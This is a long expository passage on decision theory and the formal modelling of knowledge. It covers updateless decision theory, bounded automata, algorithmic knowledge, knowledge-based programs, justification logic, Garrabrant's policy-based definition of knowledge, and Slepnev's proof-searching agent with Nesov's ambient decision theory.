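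If neither player can have more than 99 states, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Without the limit, both players defect in every round of every equilibrium. Abraham Neyman published results of this kind in 1985. He also showed that, in long games, players who randomise among automata can come close to full cooperation even if they have more states than rounds, as long as the limit on states does not grow too quickly with the number of rounds.

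In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein studied players who can use an automaton of any size but prefer the smaller of two that earn the same. In his infinitely repeated game, two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because both always cooperate and never use their "defect" state. Either could switch to an automaton that always cooperates and earn just as much with one state fewer. But then the other would do better by always defecting. In equilibrium, play reaches every state of each automaton, so players cannot keep a state just for a threat they never carry out.

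### Choosing the whole policy at once

In February 2010 Dai found that his original algorithm, now known as UDT1, fails at a simple coordination problem. Omega copies the agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. They get $10 each if their choices differ and nothing if their choices match.

On input 1, UDT1 considers what would follow if it returned A. Suppose it concludes that copy 2 would then return A as well. Nothing in the problem distinguishes A from B, so it must also conclude that returning B would go with copy 2 returning B, and both options appear to be worth nothing. Suppose instead it concludes that copy 2 would return the opposite letter, whichever letter copy 1 returns. Both options then appear to be worth $10, and the agent might as well return A. But the other copy reasons the same way on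 input 2 and also returns A, so they both get nothing.

Dai's revision, UDT1.1, sets the input aside and compares complete maps from inputs to outputs:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Both copies go through the maps in the same order, so they break the tie the same way. If they select the third row, copy 1 returns its entry, A, and copy 2 returns its entry, B.

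McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the two versions formally. Let *E* be a combination of execution histories, one for each world program, and let U(E) be its utility. On input X, UDT1 gives each output Y the score

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E),

where M is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to E if the agent returns Y on input X. UDT1.1 instead scores each map *f*:

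EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E).

It finds the map f* with the highest score and then returns f*(X). As McAllister points out, the search for f* does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers f* needs to run the search only once.

UDT1 has trouble even without a tie. If the third row paid $11, it would be the only best map, but the fact that copy 1 chooses A still would not determine how much anyone gets. One participant in the later discussion objected, correctly, that UDT1 could succeed with the right mathematical intuition, but whoever supplies that intuition has already solved the coordination problem. UDT1.1 solves it by search, at least when the copies run the same code. Two different programs might list the maps in different orders, break the tie differently, and both choose A.

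The search is easy with four maps, but an agent with ten binary observations has 2¹⁰²⁴ maps, and searching them at a billion billion per second would take about 10²⁹⁰ seconds. If the rows are independent, as in Zoe's original problem, the agent can choose each row separately and evaluate only 2,048 options. This does not work in the copying problem, because the value of one row depends on the other.

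McAllister's version does not require the agent to consider every map. For example, an agent could search only the maps computed by the roughly two million programs of up to 20 bits, though it might then miss the best map. Another participant argued that a strategy should not be a single map, because an agent receives an input, responds, and then gets another input that may depend on its response. One map can still describe such a strategy, because Dai's inputs contain all the agent's memories. But as a table, that map grows in the same way as the one for tit-for-tat, and a program that keeps a small memory is much more practical.

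### Most tables have no short program

A table with 1,024 binary rows is a string of 1,024 bits. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ of these tables, but only 2¹⁰¹⁴ − 1 programs shorter than 1,014 bits. Each program produces at most one table, so fewer than one table in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. Changing the programming language does not help much, because a program in one language will run in another once someone adds an interpreter, whose length is the same for every table.

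A parameterised program is short only if the states it produces have something in common. The parity policy is very regular, unlike a typical policy, which has no regularity. Even a regular policy may be too small for a program to save space. For example, K has nine lines, but its table has only eight rows.

An agent needs a policy that is quick to run as well as short, and counting lines of code measures only its length. The agent wants the best policy rather than a typical one, and if the world program and the mathematical intuition are both short programs, the best policy has a short description too: "run UDT1.1 on this world". But an agent with ten binary observations would have to compare 2¹⁰²⁴ maps to get even one row of the table from this description. The parity program is just as exact and needs only ten additions.

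### Telling whether two programs agree

Tables also have the advantage that anyone can check whether two of them are the same by comparing them row by row. No general method can tell whether two programs with unlimited inputs always agree. To see why, take any program H that has no input. Let program A return 0 for every number *n*. Let program B run H for *n* steps, and return 1 if H has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. A and B agree on every input exactly when H never stops. A method that could always tell whether two programs agree could therefore also tell whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

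When there are only ten binary inputs and both programs always stop, one can settle the question by running them on all 1,024 combinations. But this takes the time that a compact representation was supposed to save.

The result affects Dai's theory directly, because the agent needs to know whether another program S′ always gives the same output as S. It can prove this in some cases, but no procedure gives the correct answer in every case. The result also affects Nesov's proposal, because if states of knowledge are arbitrary programs, an agent may have two descriptions of what is in effect the same state and be unable to find out that they match.

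Restricting the language can avoid this. Comparing two automata with *m* and *n* states only requires following both at once and checking at most *m* × *n* pairs of states. For two automata that play tit-for-tat, that is at most four pairs, even though their tables for 100 rounds have 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 rows each. However, the restriction makes some simple policies impossible to express. For example, if the game has no last round, no finite automaton can cooperate exactly when its opponent has cooperated more often than defected, because it would have to remember a difference that can grow without limit. The modal formulas in a later section are another restricted language, designed for agents that reason about what their opponents provably do.

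## Theories in which knowledge is an algorithm or a proof

Nesov did not say which kind of program or proof he meant. The five theories below each specify one kind exactly, although their authors had other aims, and the comparisons with his proposal are reconstructions. Four of the five began before 2009.

### Algorithmic knowledge

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced algorithmic knowledge in 1994. In their framework, an agent runs an algorithm to find out what it knows. Given a statement φ, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows φ exactly when the answer is "Yes".

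*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* calls an algorithm sound if φ is true in every world the agent considers possible when the algorithm answers "Yes", and false in at least one of those worlds when it answers "No". A "No" from a sound algorithm therefore means that the agent does not know φ, though φ may still be true. Soundness places no condition on the answer "?". Algorithms do not have to be sound, and *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that one could return "Yes" arbitrarily.

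Here is a small sound algorithm for statements of the form "*n* is composite", which looks for a divisor of *n* up to some limit:

```
def composite(n, limit):
    for d in range(2, limit + 1):
        if d * d > n:
            return "No"
        if n % d == 0:
            return "Yes"
    return "?"
```

The answer for 8,051 is "?" with a limit of 50 and "Yes" with a limit of 100, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. In the possible-worlds model every agent already knows this, but here an agent knows it only after enough calculation. The limit also settles an ambiguity in Nesov's word "resolve", because it specifies how much of the program the agent has run. In the 1994 version the algorithm can change from one state to the next, so the limit could rise as the agent keeps calculating.

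Algorithmic knowledge avoids logical omniscience, but Pucella notes in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* that it obeys no interesting logical laws unless one restricts the algorithms. For example, an agent's algorithm might answer "Yes" for both *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but "?" for *q*.

Pucella's restriction is to algorithms that apply fixed deduction rules. The agent's observations are its starting facts, and it explicitly knows whatever it can derive from them. It implicitly knows whatever is true in every state in which it would have the same observations. His example is an eavesdropper who follows three rules:

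- Anyone who receives a message has it.
- Anyone who has an encrypted message and the key that opens it has the contents.
- Anyone who has two messages joined together has each of them.

Suppose the eavesdropper receives three items: a secret encrypted with key 1, the decryption key for that secret encrypted with key 2, and the decryption key for the second item. The eavesdropper can obtain the secret by decrypting the second item and then the first. Without the third item, the rules produce nothing new, even if the encrypted text determines the secret. A participant in the exchange can also implicitly know that the eavesdropper cannot explicitly know the secret, which is what a designer of secure protocols wants to establish.

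This version resembles a parameterised program in that the rules stay the same and the observations determine what explicit knowledge the rules produce. If the rules are quick to apply, the agent can feasibly compute everything it knows according to the theory.

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) raises a worry about treating knowledge as the possession of an algorithm. It seems natural to assume that anyone who knows how to compute *f* and *g* efficiently also knows how to compute *f* + *g* efficiently. Applying enough assumptions like this indefinitely might produce an agent who can compute anything efficiently, which would be another form of omniscience. Alan Cobham showed in the 1960s that closing a few simple functions under suitable ways of combining functions gives exactly the functions computable in polynomial time, so such assumptions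 need not lead to omniscience. However, no human could compute some of these functions in a lifetime, so an agent who knows how to compute all of them is still an idealisation.

### Programs that test what the agent knows

Knowledge-based programs make an agent's actions depend directly on what it knows, whereas algorithmic knowledge does not specify how an agent should act. Halpern and Ronald Fagin introduced these programs in 1989 and developed them with Moses and Vardi in the 1990s. A simple one repeats the instruction "if you know that *x* = 0, add 1 to *y*" forever.

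An ordinary program can test whether *x* = 0 by looking up *x*, but a test for knowledge requires more than looking up a value. An agent's local state contains all the information available to it, and the agent knows φ if φ is true at every point where it would have the same local state. Which points exist depends on how the agent behaves, and its behaviour depends on the tests.

van der Meyden and Vardi (2013), in *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, explain why this is not a vicious circle:

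1. Choose an ordinary protocol P, a function from local states to actions that contains no knowledge tests.
2. Generate every run that P allows in the given context, which specifies the possible starting conditions and how the environment behaves.
3. Use these runs to evaluate the knowledge tests.
4. Check whether the program now prescribes the same action as P at every point.

If it does, P implements the program. Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, shows how much the context matters by running the program about *x* and *y* in three of them. In each case *y* starts at 0 and *x* never changes:

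| Context | What the program does |
|---|---|
| The agent sees *x* and *y*, and *x* can be any natural number | *y* grows forever if *x* is 0 and stays at 0 otherwise |
| The agent sees only *y*, and *x* can be any natural number | *y* stays at 0 |
| The agent sees only *y*, and *x* is always 0 | *y* grows forever |

In the last context, the agent knows that *x* is 0 without observing it, because no run contains any other value.

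Each context here has exactly one implementation, but other contexts can have several or none. Zoe's yard can illustrate all three cases. Her local state is either "cluck" or "silence", so she has four policies.

| Program | Policies that implement it |
|---|---|
| If you know there is a hen, go out; otherwise stay in. | One: go out only after a cluck |
| If you know you will go out, go out; otherwise stay in. | All four |
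| If you know you will go out, stay in; otherwise go out. | None |

Zoe knows her own policy, because it holds in every run. If her policy is to go out after a cluck, then after a cluck she knows she will go out. The second program prescribes whatever her policy prescribes, and the third prescribes the opposite. Both programs cause trouble because they test what she will do next. In the more restricted language of *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (2010), where tests cannot refer to other times, every program has a unique implementation.

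The third program looks contrived, but experts have written one like it by accident. Halpern and Moses, in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, describe a sender that has to get one bit to a receiver over a line that delivers every message after exactly five rounds. If the sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, it sends ten messages. If it stops once it knows the bit has arrived, it sends five. One message would be enough, so it seems best to stop as soon as the sender knows that the bit *will* arrive:

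**if** the sender knows that the receiver will eventually have the bit, **then** do nothing, **else** send it.

But if the sender's protocol is to send the bit, the sender knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not send it. If its protocol is never to send the bit, the bit will never arrive, so it should send it. Therefore no protocol implements the program. The program appeared in a draft of the textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, who took several months to notice the problem.

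Changing the test to "the sender knows that if it does nothing, the bit will arrive" does not help when "if" is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. A sender that is about to send knows that "it does nothing" is false, so it knows the conditional is true, and the program again prescribes not sending. A later section covers a similar problem for agents that prove the consequences of their own actions.

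Halpern and Moses instead use a counterfactual conditional, which concerns what would happen in the closest runs where the sender does nothing. Because these runs may violate the sender's protocol, Halpern and Moses must add every possible run to the system. They rank the runs by plausibility, with those that follow the protocol at rank 0 and all others at higher, less plausible ranks. They also replace knowledge with belief, so that the sender still believes it will follow its protocol. With the natural choice of closest runs, the sender now sends the bit once and stops.

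#### Nash equilibrium as a knowledge-based program

Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, apply the same idea to games. A player *i* runs the following program, where EUᵢ is her expected payoff and > is the counterfactual "if … were the case, … would be":

**for each** strategy S: **if** Bᵢ(*i* is about to play S, and for all *x*, if EUᵢ = *x* then for every S′, (*i* plays S′) > (EUᵢ ≤ *x*)), **then** play S.

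Bᵢ means that player *i* gives the statement probability 1. In words, she plays S if she believes that she is about to play it and that no other strategy would earn her more.

To connect this to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, let each player's initial state suggest a strategy to her. The protocol is simply to play the suggested strategy. All the players have the same prior, meaning the same initial probabilities for every combination of suggestions. A combination of strategies, possibly randomised, is a Nash equilibrium exactly when there is a common prior such that:

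- the prior gives each combination of suggestions the probability with which the players would choose it,
- the suggestions to different players are independent, and
- the protocol implements the program.

In a Nash equilibrium, every strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other players' strategies, so the program approves of any strategy suggested to her. Conversely, if the program approves of every suggestion that has positive probability, those suggestions are all best responses, so the combination is an equilibrium.

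Dropping the requirement of independence gives correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator can coordinate the players. Take this game, with Alice choosing the row and Bob the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players randomise equally between their strategies, they are in a Nash equilibrium and get 2 each on average. If a mediator picks one of the three cells other than bottom right at random and tells each player only their own strategy, they get 8/3 each on average. When Alice hears "top", she considers left and right equally likely, so both of her strategies are worth 2 and she has no reason to disobey. When she hears "bottom", she knows that Bob heard "left", and obeying gives her 4 rather than 3. Only the prior differs between the two cases; the program is the same. If the players can also have different priors from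 each other, the program yields the rationalizable strategies, which are best responses to some belief about opponents who also choose best responses to such beliefs.

The program's verdict depends on which runs count as closest. When Halpern and Moses consider what would happen if Alice played something else, they hold Bob's strategy fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program therefore rules out cooperation, even if the players run identical source code and could not make different choices from each other. A theory that accounts for this logical dependence would have to define the closest runs differently.

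Agents that run these programs are still logically omniscient, because an agent again knows whatever is true at every point it cannot rule out. But the programs describe precisely how an agent's own behaviour contributes to its knowledge. Halpern and Moses give an example from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A player sees how a fair coin lands, then either stops and collects 2 or continues. If he continues, he forgets how the coin landed and has to guess, doing well if he is right and badly if he is wrong. Suppose he plans to stop on heads, and to continue on tails and guess tails. If he sees heads, he would rather switch to continuing and guessing heads. In the game tree, the two situations in which he guesses are indistinguishable, but if he remembers which plan he is following, he can work out how the coin landed.

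An agent can also behave as its knowledge requires without storing that knowledge. Van der Meyden and Vardi describe a switch with an unreliable indicator light. A machine that flips the switch at every step needs only one memory state. Anyone who remembered all the steps could count them and know whether the switch was on, but the machine's state is the same whether the switch is on or off. Requiring the machine to report what it knows makes it store the knowledge too, which takes more states. For one agent in a finite environment, their method determines whether a knowledge-based program has an implementation and constructs one if it does. For two agents who each see only part of the environment, the corresponding problem is undecidable in general.

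### Knowledge with its proof attached

In ordinary epistemic logic, KP means that the agent knows P, but doesn't indicate how. Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs, which he set out in a 2001 paper, uses formulas of the form t:P, meaning "*t* is a proof of P". Justification logic grew out of this system and covers other kinds of evidence, so *Necessity as justified truth* (2012) reads t:P as "*t* is a justification for P".

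Besides the axioms of propositional logic, the Logic of Proofs has these three:

- **Application.** s:(P → Q) → (t:P → (s·t):Q). Combining a proof of "if P then Q" with a proof of P gives a proof of Q.
- **Sum.** s:P → (s+t):P, and t:P → (s+t):P. Putting two proofs together does not spoil either of them.
- **Checking.** t:P → !t:(t:P). If *t* proves P, then !*t* is a proof that it does.

Application and checking are the derivability conditions D2 and D3 with the proofs written explicitly. The system also has a reflection axiom, t:P → P, and, for each axiom, a constant that stands for its proof.

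For each specific t, PA proves the reflection principle t:P → P, because it can decide whether t is a proof of P. If t is a proof of P, PA proves P, and otherwise it proves that t:P is false. The implication follows in both cases. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, by which PA proves □P → P only if it proves P. □P means that some proof of P exists, so proving □P → P requires proving the implication for all proofs at once, which PA cannot do unless it proves P.

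Zoe's reasoning about the hen and the dog works here too. Let C mean that there was a cluck, H that there is a hen, W that she whistled, Q that no paws followed (quiet), and N that there is no dog. The earlier *r* and *t* prove C → H and W → (Q → N), and *x*, *y* and *z* are again evidence for C, W and Q. Then:

1. By application to *r* and *x*, (r·x):H.
2. By application to *t* and *y*, (t·y):(Q → N).
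3. By application to this and *z*, ((t·y)·z):N.
4. H → (N → (H ∧ N)) is an axiom of propositional logic, so it has a constant *a*, and a:(H → (N → (H ∧ N))).
5. By application to 4 and 1, (a·(r·x)):(N → (H ∧ N)).
6. By application to 5 and 3, ((a·(r·x))·((t·y)·z)):(H ∧ N).

The final term is a complete record of how Zoe can know that there is a hen and no dog. Here, as in the earlier proof with open assumptions, "resolve" has the precise meaning of substituting evidence for a variable.

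Justification logic lets knowledge spread to consequences, but each step makes the term longer. Someone can know the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and have short proofs of them, without having a term for Goldbach's conjecture. Artemov and Roman Kuznets turned this into a test for logical omniscience. A system passes if, whenever a statement "F is known" is valid in it, F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that statement. Justification logic passes because the length of the term t in t:F reflects the length of a proof of F. Ordinary epistemic logic fails under standard assumptions in complexity theory, because KF is only one symbol longer than F, while the shortest proof of F may be enormous.

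The test compares proofs within one system, so nobody can pass it by adding F as a new axiom, which is the move Parikh used in arguing against complexity. But the test covers only the length of a proof, not the time needed to find it. Justification logic can distinguish an agent who has a proof from one who doesn't, but it doesn't explain how either agent searched for one.

*Necessity as justified truth* builds on an earlier logic that also avoids omniscience, by representing what an agent knows as an explicit set of true propositions. That logic does not explain why the agent knows these propositions, so the paper adds justifications.

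### Deriving states from choices between programs

Most decision theories begin with a set of possible states of the world. In Leonard Savage's standard version from 1954, an act is a function from states to outcomes, and an agent whose preferences among acts meet certain conditions behaves as if it maximised expected utility. But the options people face in real life do not come with a list of states. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts with programs instead and derives the states from the agent's preferences.

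The language contains primitive choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and tests, which are true-or-false statements about the world that can be combined with "and" and "not". If *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are choices, then "**if** *t* **then** *a* **else** *b*" is also a choice. The agent also has a theory, a set of tests it takes to be true.

With *n* basic tests there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers, which the authors call atoms. For Zoe, the tests "hen" and "dog" give four atoms, the same as her four possible worlds. Each program then assigns a primitive choice to every atom that her theory allows. The theorem uses these axioms, where a ≽ b means that the agent considers *a* at least as good as *b*:

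- **A1 (completeness).** For any two choices, a ≽ b or b ≽ a.
- **A2 (cancellation).** Take two lists of choices, a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ. Suppose that at every allowed atom both lists give the same primitive choices, each the same number of times, though perhaps in a different order. If aᵢ ≽ bᵢ for every pair except the last, then bₙ ≽ aₙ.
- **A2′.** The same holds if the last pair occurs several times.

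For example, suppose one list contains "go out" and "stay in", and the other contains "if hen then go out else stay in" and "if hen then stay in else go out". Whether or not there is a hen, each list gives going out once and staying in once. If Zoe likes "go out" at least as much as "if hen then go out else stay in", then A2 requires her to like "if hen then stay in else go out" at least as much as "stay in". This makes sense because both comparisons concern only whether to go out or stay in when there is no hen.

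The theorem states that preferences satisfy A2′ if and only if one can find a finite set of states, a finite set of outcomes, an interpretation of each program as a function from states to outcomes, and a set V of pairs (*u*, *p*) of a utility function and a probability distribution, such that

a ≽ b exactly when Σₛ p(s) u(a(s)) ≥ Σₛ p(s) u(b(s)) for every (u, p) in V.

If the preferences are also complete, a single pair is enough, and the states can be the allowed atoms. If they are incomplete, each state may also have to specify one way of completing them, as though the agent were uncertain about its own preferences. A similar theorem holds for a language that includes randomised choices.

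The outcomes are constructed too, which weakens the result. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that separating beliefs from desires in this way makes sense only if the outcomes have some independent justification. Many different probabilities may also fit the same preferences. Suppose there is one test *t*, and an agent ranks *a* first, then "if t then a else b", then "if t then b else a", then *b*. Any probability of *t* above 1/2 fits these preferences, so they don't determine whether the agent is almost undecided about *t* or almost certain of it.

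So far this agent is logically omniscient, because A2 makes it indifferent between logically equivalent programs. For instance, it has to recognise that "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is the same test as "not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))". The theory avoids this by allowing only a finite set of tests in programs and letting a state assign any answers to them, including contradictory ones. The representation theorems still hold, and their proofs barely change. The new states are like Hintikka's impossible possible worlds.

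This helps explain experiments in which wording affects people's choices. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when the statistics described how many patients lived, and 44% did when the same statistics described how many died. If someone's theory does not include the equivalence of "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die", the two statements are different tests for that person, and the programs that use them can have different values.

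When the agent learns that *t* is true, it conditions its probabilities on *t*, which determines which branch to follow in every program that begins with "if t". The language has no way to express doing one thing and then another, so it can't represent Zoe's decision to whistle and then listen for paws.

### Knowledge as the ability to act on a fact

In the forum post *Knowledge is Freedom*, Scott Garrabrant also starts with choices, but he defines knowledge in terms of the policies available to an agent. Let E be the set of possible environments and A the set of actions. Garrabrant calls any function from E to A a policy, so a policy can depend on more than the agent observes. Let P be the set of policies that the agent could carry out. A fact φ assigns a value, such as "yes" or "no", to each environment.

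Choosing a policy p_f from P for each value *f* of the fact φ defines a conditional policy. In environment *e*, the conditional policy checks the value of the fact and follows the corresponding policy, so it takes the action p_φ(e)(e). The agent knows φ if every conditional policy formed in this way is also in P.

Zoe has two actions and four possible worlds, so there are 16 functions from worlds to actions. She can carry out four of them: always go out, always stay in, go out only if there is a hen, and go out only if there is no hen. If she follows any one of these when there is a hen and any other when there is not, the result is always one of the same four, so she knows whether there is a hen. But she cannot carry out "go out only if there is no dog", which combines staying in when there is a dog with going out when there is not, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

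#### Why an agent cannot know its own action

If the agent is part of its environment, the action it takes is also a fact about the environment. Garrabrant argues that the agent cannot know this fact:

1. Suppose the agent has at least two actions, *a* and *b*, and could carry out "always *a*" and "always *b*".
2. If it knew its own action, it could also carry out any combination of these two policies that depends on this action.
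3. One such combination is "take *b* if you take *a*, and take *a* if you do not".
4. No environment can contain an agent that carries out this policy, because whatever it does, the policy requires something else.
5. So the agent does not know its own action.

This is essentially the program for Zoe that had no implementation: "If you know you will go out, stay in; otherwise go out." Halpern and Moses fault the program, because in their framework the agent always knows its protocol. Garrabrant instead takes the missing policy to mean that the agent lacks the knowledge. His conclusion depends on his definition of knowledge, because an agent that has already made up its mind may know, in the ordinary sense, what it will do without being able to do the opposite of what it does.

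#### Partial knowledge

Garrabrant also describes ways to know a fact partially. Suppose the fact has four possible values, 0 to 3, and an action consists of two binary choices, one after the other. Then 4⁴ = 256 policies depend only on the fact. The table shows how many are available to different agents; the counts follow from his descriptions.

| What the agent can do | Policies |
|---|---|
| Nothing that depends on the fact | 4 |
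| Act on whether the value is odd or even | 16 |
| Learn the value after the first choice | 32 |
| Learn the value after the first choice, but only by using that choice to pay for it | 18 |
| Work out whether the value is odd, or whether it is above 1, but not both in time | 28 |
| Act on the exact value | 256 |

An agent that can calculate either whether a value is odd or whether it is above 1, but not both, has more options than one that can only calculate whether it is odd. By the definition, though, the first agent does not know whether the value is odd. It could follow a policy based on whether the value is above 1, or the same policy with the actions swapped, but it would need both calculations to choose between these two policies according to whether the value is odd.

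Other agents might know something related to the fact, such as a signal that sometimes reveals the exact value and otherwise leaves it open, or a proxy that is wrong in a few environments. The agent that learns the value after its first choice is an example of how to treat an agent moving through time as a single timeless agent with partial knowledge of what it will learn.

#### Does the definition describe knowledge?

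One reader thought that Garrabrant's definition of knowledge in terms of decision theory was contrived and a poor fit. Some of its consequences support this. Under his definition, if Zoe is locked indoors, she knows every fact about the yard, because she has only one policy and the only possible combination of her policies is that same policy. If she can go out but swears never to adopt the policy of going out only when there is no hen, which is a bad policy anyway, one combination is missing and she no longer knows whether there is a hen. Garrabrant noticed both problems himself. Another reader suggested requiring policies that behave differently for different values of the fact, which would solve the problem of the locked door but not that of the oath.

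Mathematical facts cause the same problem here as in the possible-worlds model. If Goldbach's conjecture has the same truth value in every environment, a policy that depends on it always follows the same branch, so the policy is already in P and the agent knows whether the conjecture is true. Restricting P to computable policies, as Garrabrant suggests, would not change this, because a fact with only one value never makes a policy harder to compute. Avoiding the problem would require environments that differ in whether the conjecture is true.

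Garrabrant defended the approach as a way to become less confused about decision theory. He argued that an agent has to decide what to think about, so its decisions should influence how it forms beliefs. His critic found this persuasive, but thought that two of his other reasons restated UDT. Garrabrant admitted that he did not know what it means that an agent "could" carry out a policy, and had not yet connected his definition with probability or proof. A later comment proposed that an agent "could" do whatever some underlying proof process has not ruled out.

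### What becomes exact in Nesov's proposal

Each theory gives a precise version of a different part of the proposal.

| Theory | What it makes exact | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic knowledge | The difference between having a program and having its result | How knowledge leads to action |
| Knowledge-based programs | How an agent's program determines which of its states are possible | Limits on inference |
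| Justification logic | Proofs with variables that evidence can fill | Actions, and the search for proofs |
| Constructive decision theory | Choosing between programs, with states derived from the choices | Sequences of actions |
| *Knowledge is Freedom* | How knowing a fact depends on a whole set of policies | Proof and probability |

Knowledge-based programs most closely resemble the state network, since a protocol and its context generate all the states an agent can reach. They also suggest an answer to the question Nesov left open, whether states outside the agent's own network should count equally. In Halpern and Moses's version with counterfactuals, the system includes runs that violate the protocol but gives them a higher rank, so the agent believes they will not happen and uses them only to work out what would follow if it acted differently.

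## Choosing an action by proving its consequences

Halpern and Moses rank the runs that break an agent's protocol to determine what would follow if the agent acted differently. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who had been discussing updateless decision theory with Dai and Nesov, described an agent that doesn't need such a ranking. It searches for proofs about what each action leads to, then takes the action with the best outcome it has proved.

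### Slepnev's agent

Slepnev's post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) starts with two constant programs. The program `agent()` returns a number that stands for an action. The program `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both, so nothing is hidden from it or left to chance. It works as follows:

1. Fix a maximum length for proofs.
2. Go through every proof up to that length, in PA for example.
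3. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "agent() = *a* implies world() = *u*", write down *a* and *u*.
4. After the last proof, return the *a* that goes with the largest *u*.

In Newcomb's problem, let 1 mean taking only the opaque box and 2 mean taking both:

```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return opaque + 1000
    return opaque
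```

`world()` returns 1,000,000 if `agent()` = 1 and only 1,000 if `agent()` = 2, because the opaque box is then empty. The proofs of these two statements are short and use only the code of `world()`, so the agent can find them without analysing itself. It then returns 1 and gets the million. The agent also cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where `world()` calls `agent()` once for each player, because it can prove that cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1.

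The agent is deterministic, so one of the two premises is false. These are material conditionals, so for an agent that returns 1, "agent() = 2 implies world() = 7" is just as true as the statement with 1,000. The agent would go wrong if it proved the wrong ones. One reader of the post spelled out why it doesn't:

1. Suppose the search finds a second value for some action, such as "agent() = 2 implies world() = 7".
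2. Together with the statement about 1,000, this proves that agent() is not 2.
3. Anything follows from a false premise, so PA also proves "agent() = 2 implies world() = *u*" for some *u* far above a million.
4. The agent finds this proof too and returns 2.
5. PA can verify the agent's run, so it proves that agent() = 2, which contradicts step 2.

So if PA is consistent and the length limit allows the extra steps, the search finds exactly one value for each action. PA does not prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot use this argument itself and cannot rule out either action.

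The argument requires the agent to prove the implications, because an agent can choose badly even when the implications it relies on are true. Another reader imagined an agent that estimates the probability of each implication and then maximises expected utility. Suppose the world program returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but a badly designed estimator assigns 99% probability to both "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both implications are then true, the first because its premise is false, so checking the estimator for false statements would never reveal the flaw. This is a problem for Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine", which has to supply such estimates.

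Slepnev did not claim that his agent was practical. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols to check, and 100 symbols is short for a proof. He suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from outside, for instance by reading books on game theory. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) illustrates a danger of this approach by describing an agent that acts on a valid but misleading proof from a malicious source.

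He also limited his claim to worlds that depend only on what the agent returns. If `world()` can inspect the agent's code or time its calculations, it can single out any particular agent for punishment, so no agent does well in every world.

### Why not just substitute each action?

Several readers thought the proofs unnecessary. The agent could replace every call to `agent()` in the world program with 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and compare. In the program above this gives the right answer, and Slepnev admitted that his method adds little in such cases. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) has a version in which it matters:

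```
def world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return opaque + 1000
    return opaque
```

Here the predictor is a separate program, `agent2()`, which is known to give the same output as `agent()` but may otherwise differ from it. Substitution changes only the call to `agent()`, so taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 whatever `agent2()` returns. An agent that substitutes therefore takes both and ends up with 1,000. Or it may never reach a decision, because running `world2()` means running `agent2()`, and if `agent2()` also works by running `world2()`, neither ever stops.

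An agent that searches for proofs can use the fact that agent() = agent2(). Then agent() = 1 implies that agent2() = 1 and world2() = 1,000,000, and agent() = 2 implies that world2() = 1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, as before.

This works only if the agent can prove that the two programs agree, and no method can do so for every pair. The proof also has to come from the structure of the programs, for example by showing that `agent2()` is a rewritten copy. If the agent instead ran both programs and compared the results, it would have to work out its own decision before making it.

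Nesov's third version passes the agent's action to the world program as a parameter, giving `world3(action)`, and only the prediction still comes from `agent2()`. The problem is the same, but the notation makes it tempting to vary `action` while keeping the prediction fixed, a temptation Nesov called explicit dependence bias. His remedy is to plug the agent back in, which gives the constant program `world3(agent())`, and then work out from scratch how its output depends on the agent. In a comment on Slepnev's post, he went further and used a world program that calls `agent1()` and `agent2()` while the agent knows its own code as `agent3()`. The agent then appears nowhere in the world program, so all its influence has to be inferred.

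One could still substitute an action for every program equivalent to the agent, but this requires finding them all. A comment under Slepnev's later post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) points out that anyone who can do that has already solved the problem.

### Ambient decision theory

Nesov argues that an agent can control a constant program even though the program's code already determines its output. The agent doesn't know the output and may be unable to calculate it. It also doesn't know whether agent() = 1, but it can make that statement true by returning 1. Anything it can prove from the statement then becomes true as well, including statements about the world program.

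He called a proved statement of this kind a moral argument, because it calls for an action. In `world2()`, the moral argument for taking one box is

[agent() = 1 ⇒ world2() = 1,000,000] and [agent() = 2 ⇒ world2() = 1,000].

The agent's program links this statement to action 1. It needs no axiom to get from the argument to the action, because it is written to act on moral arguments.

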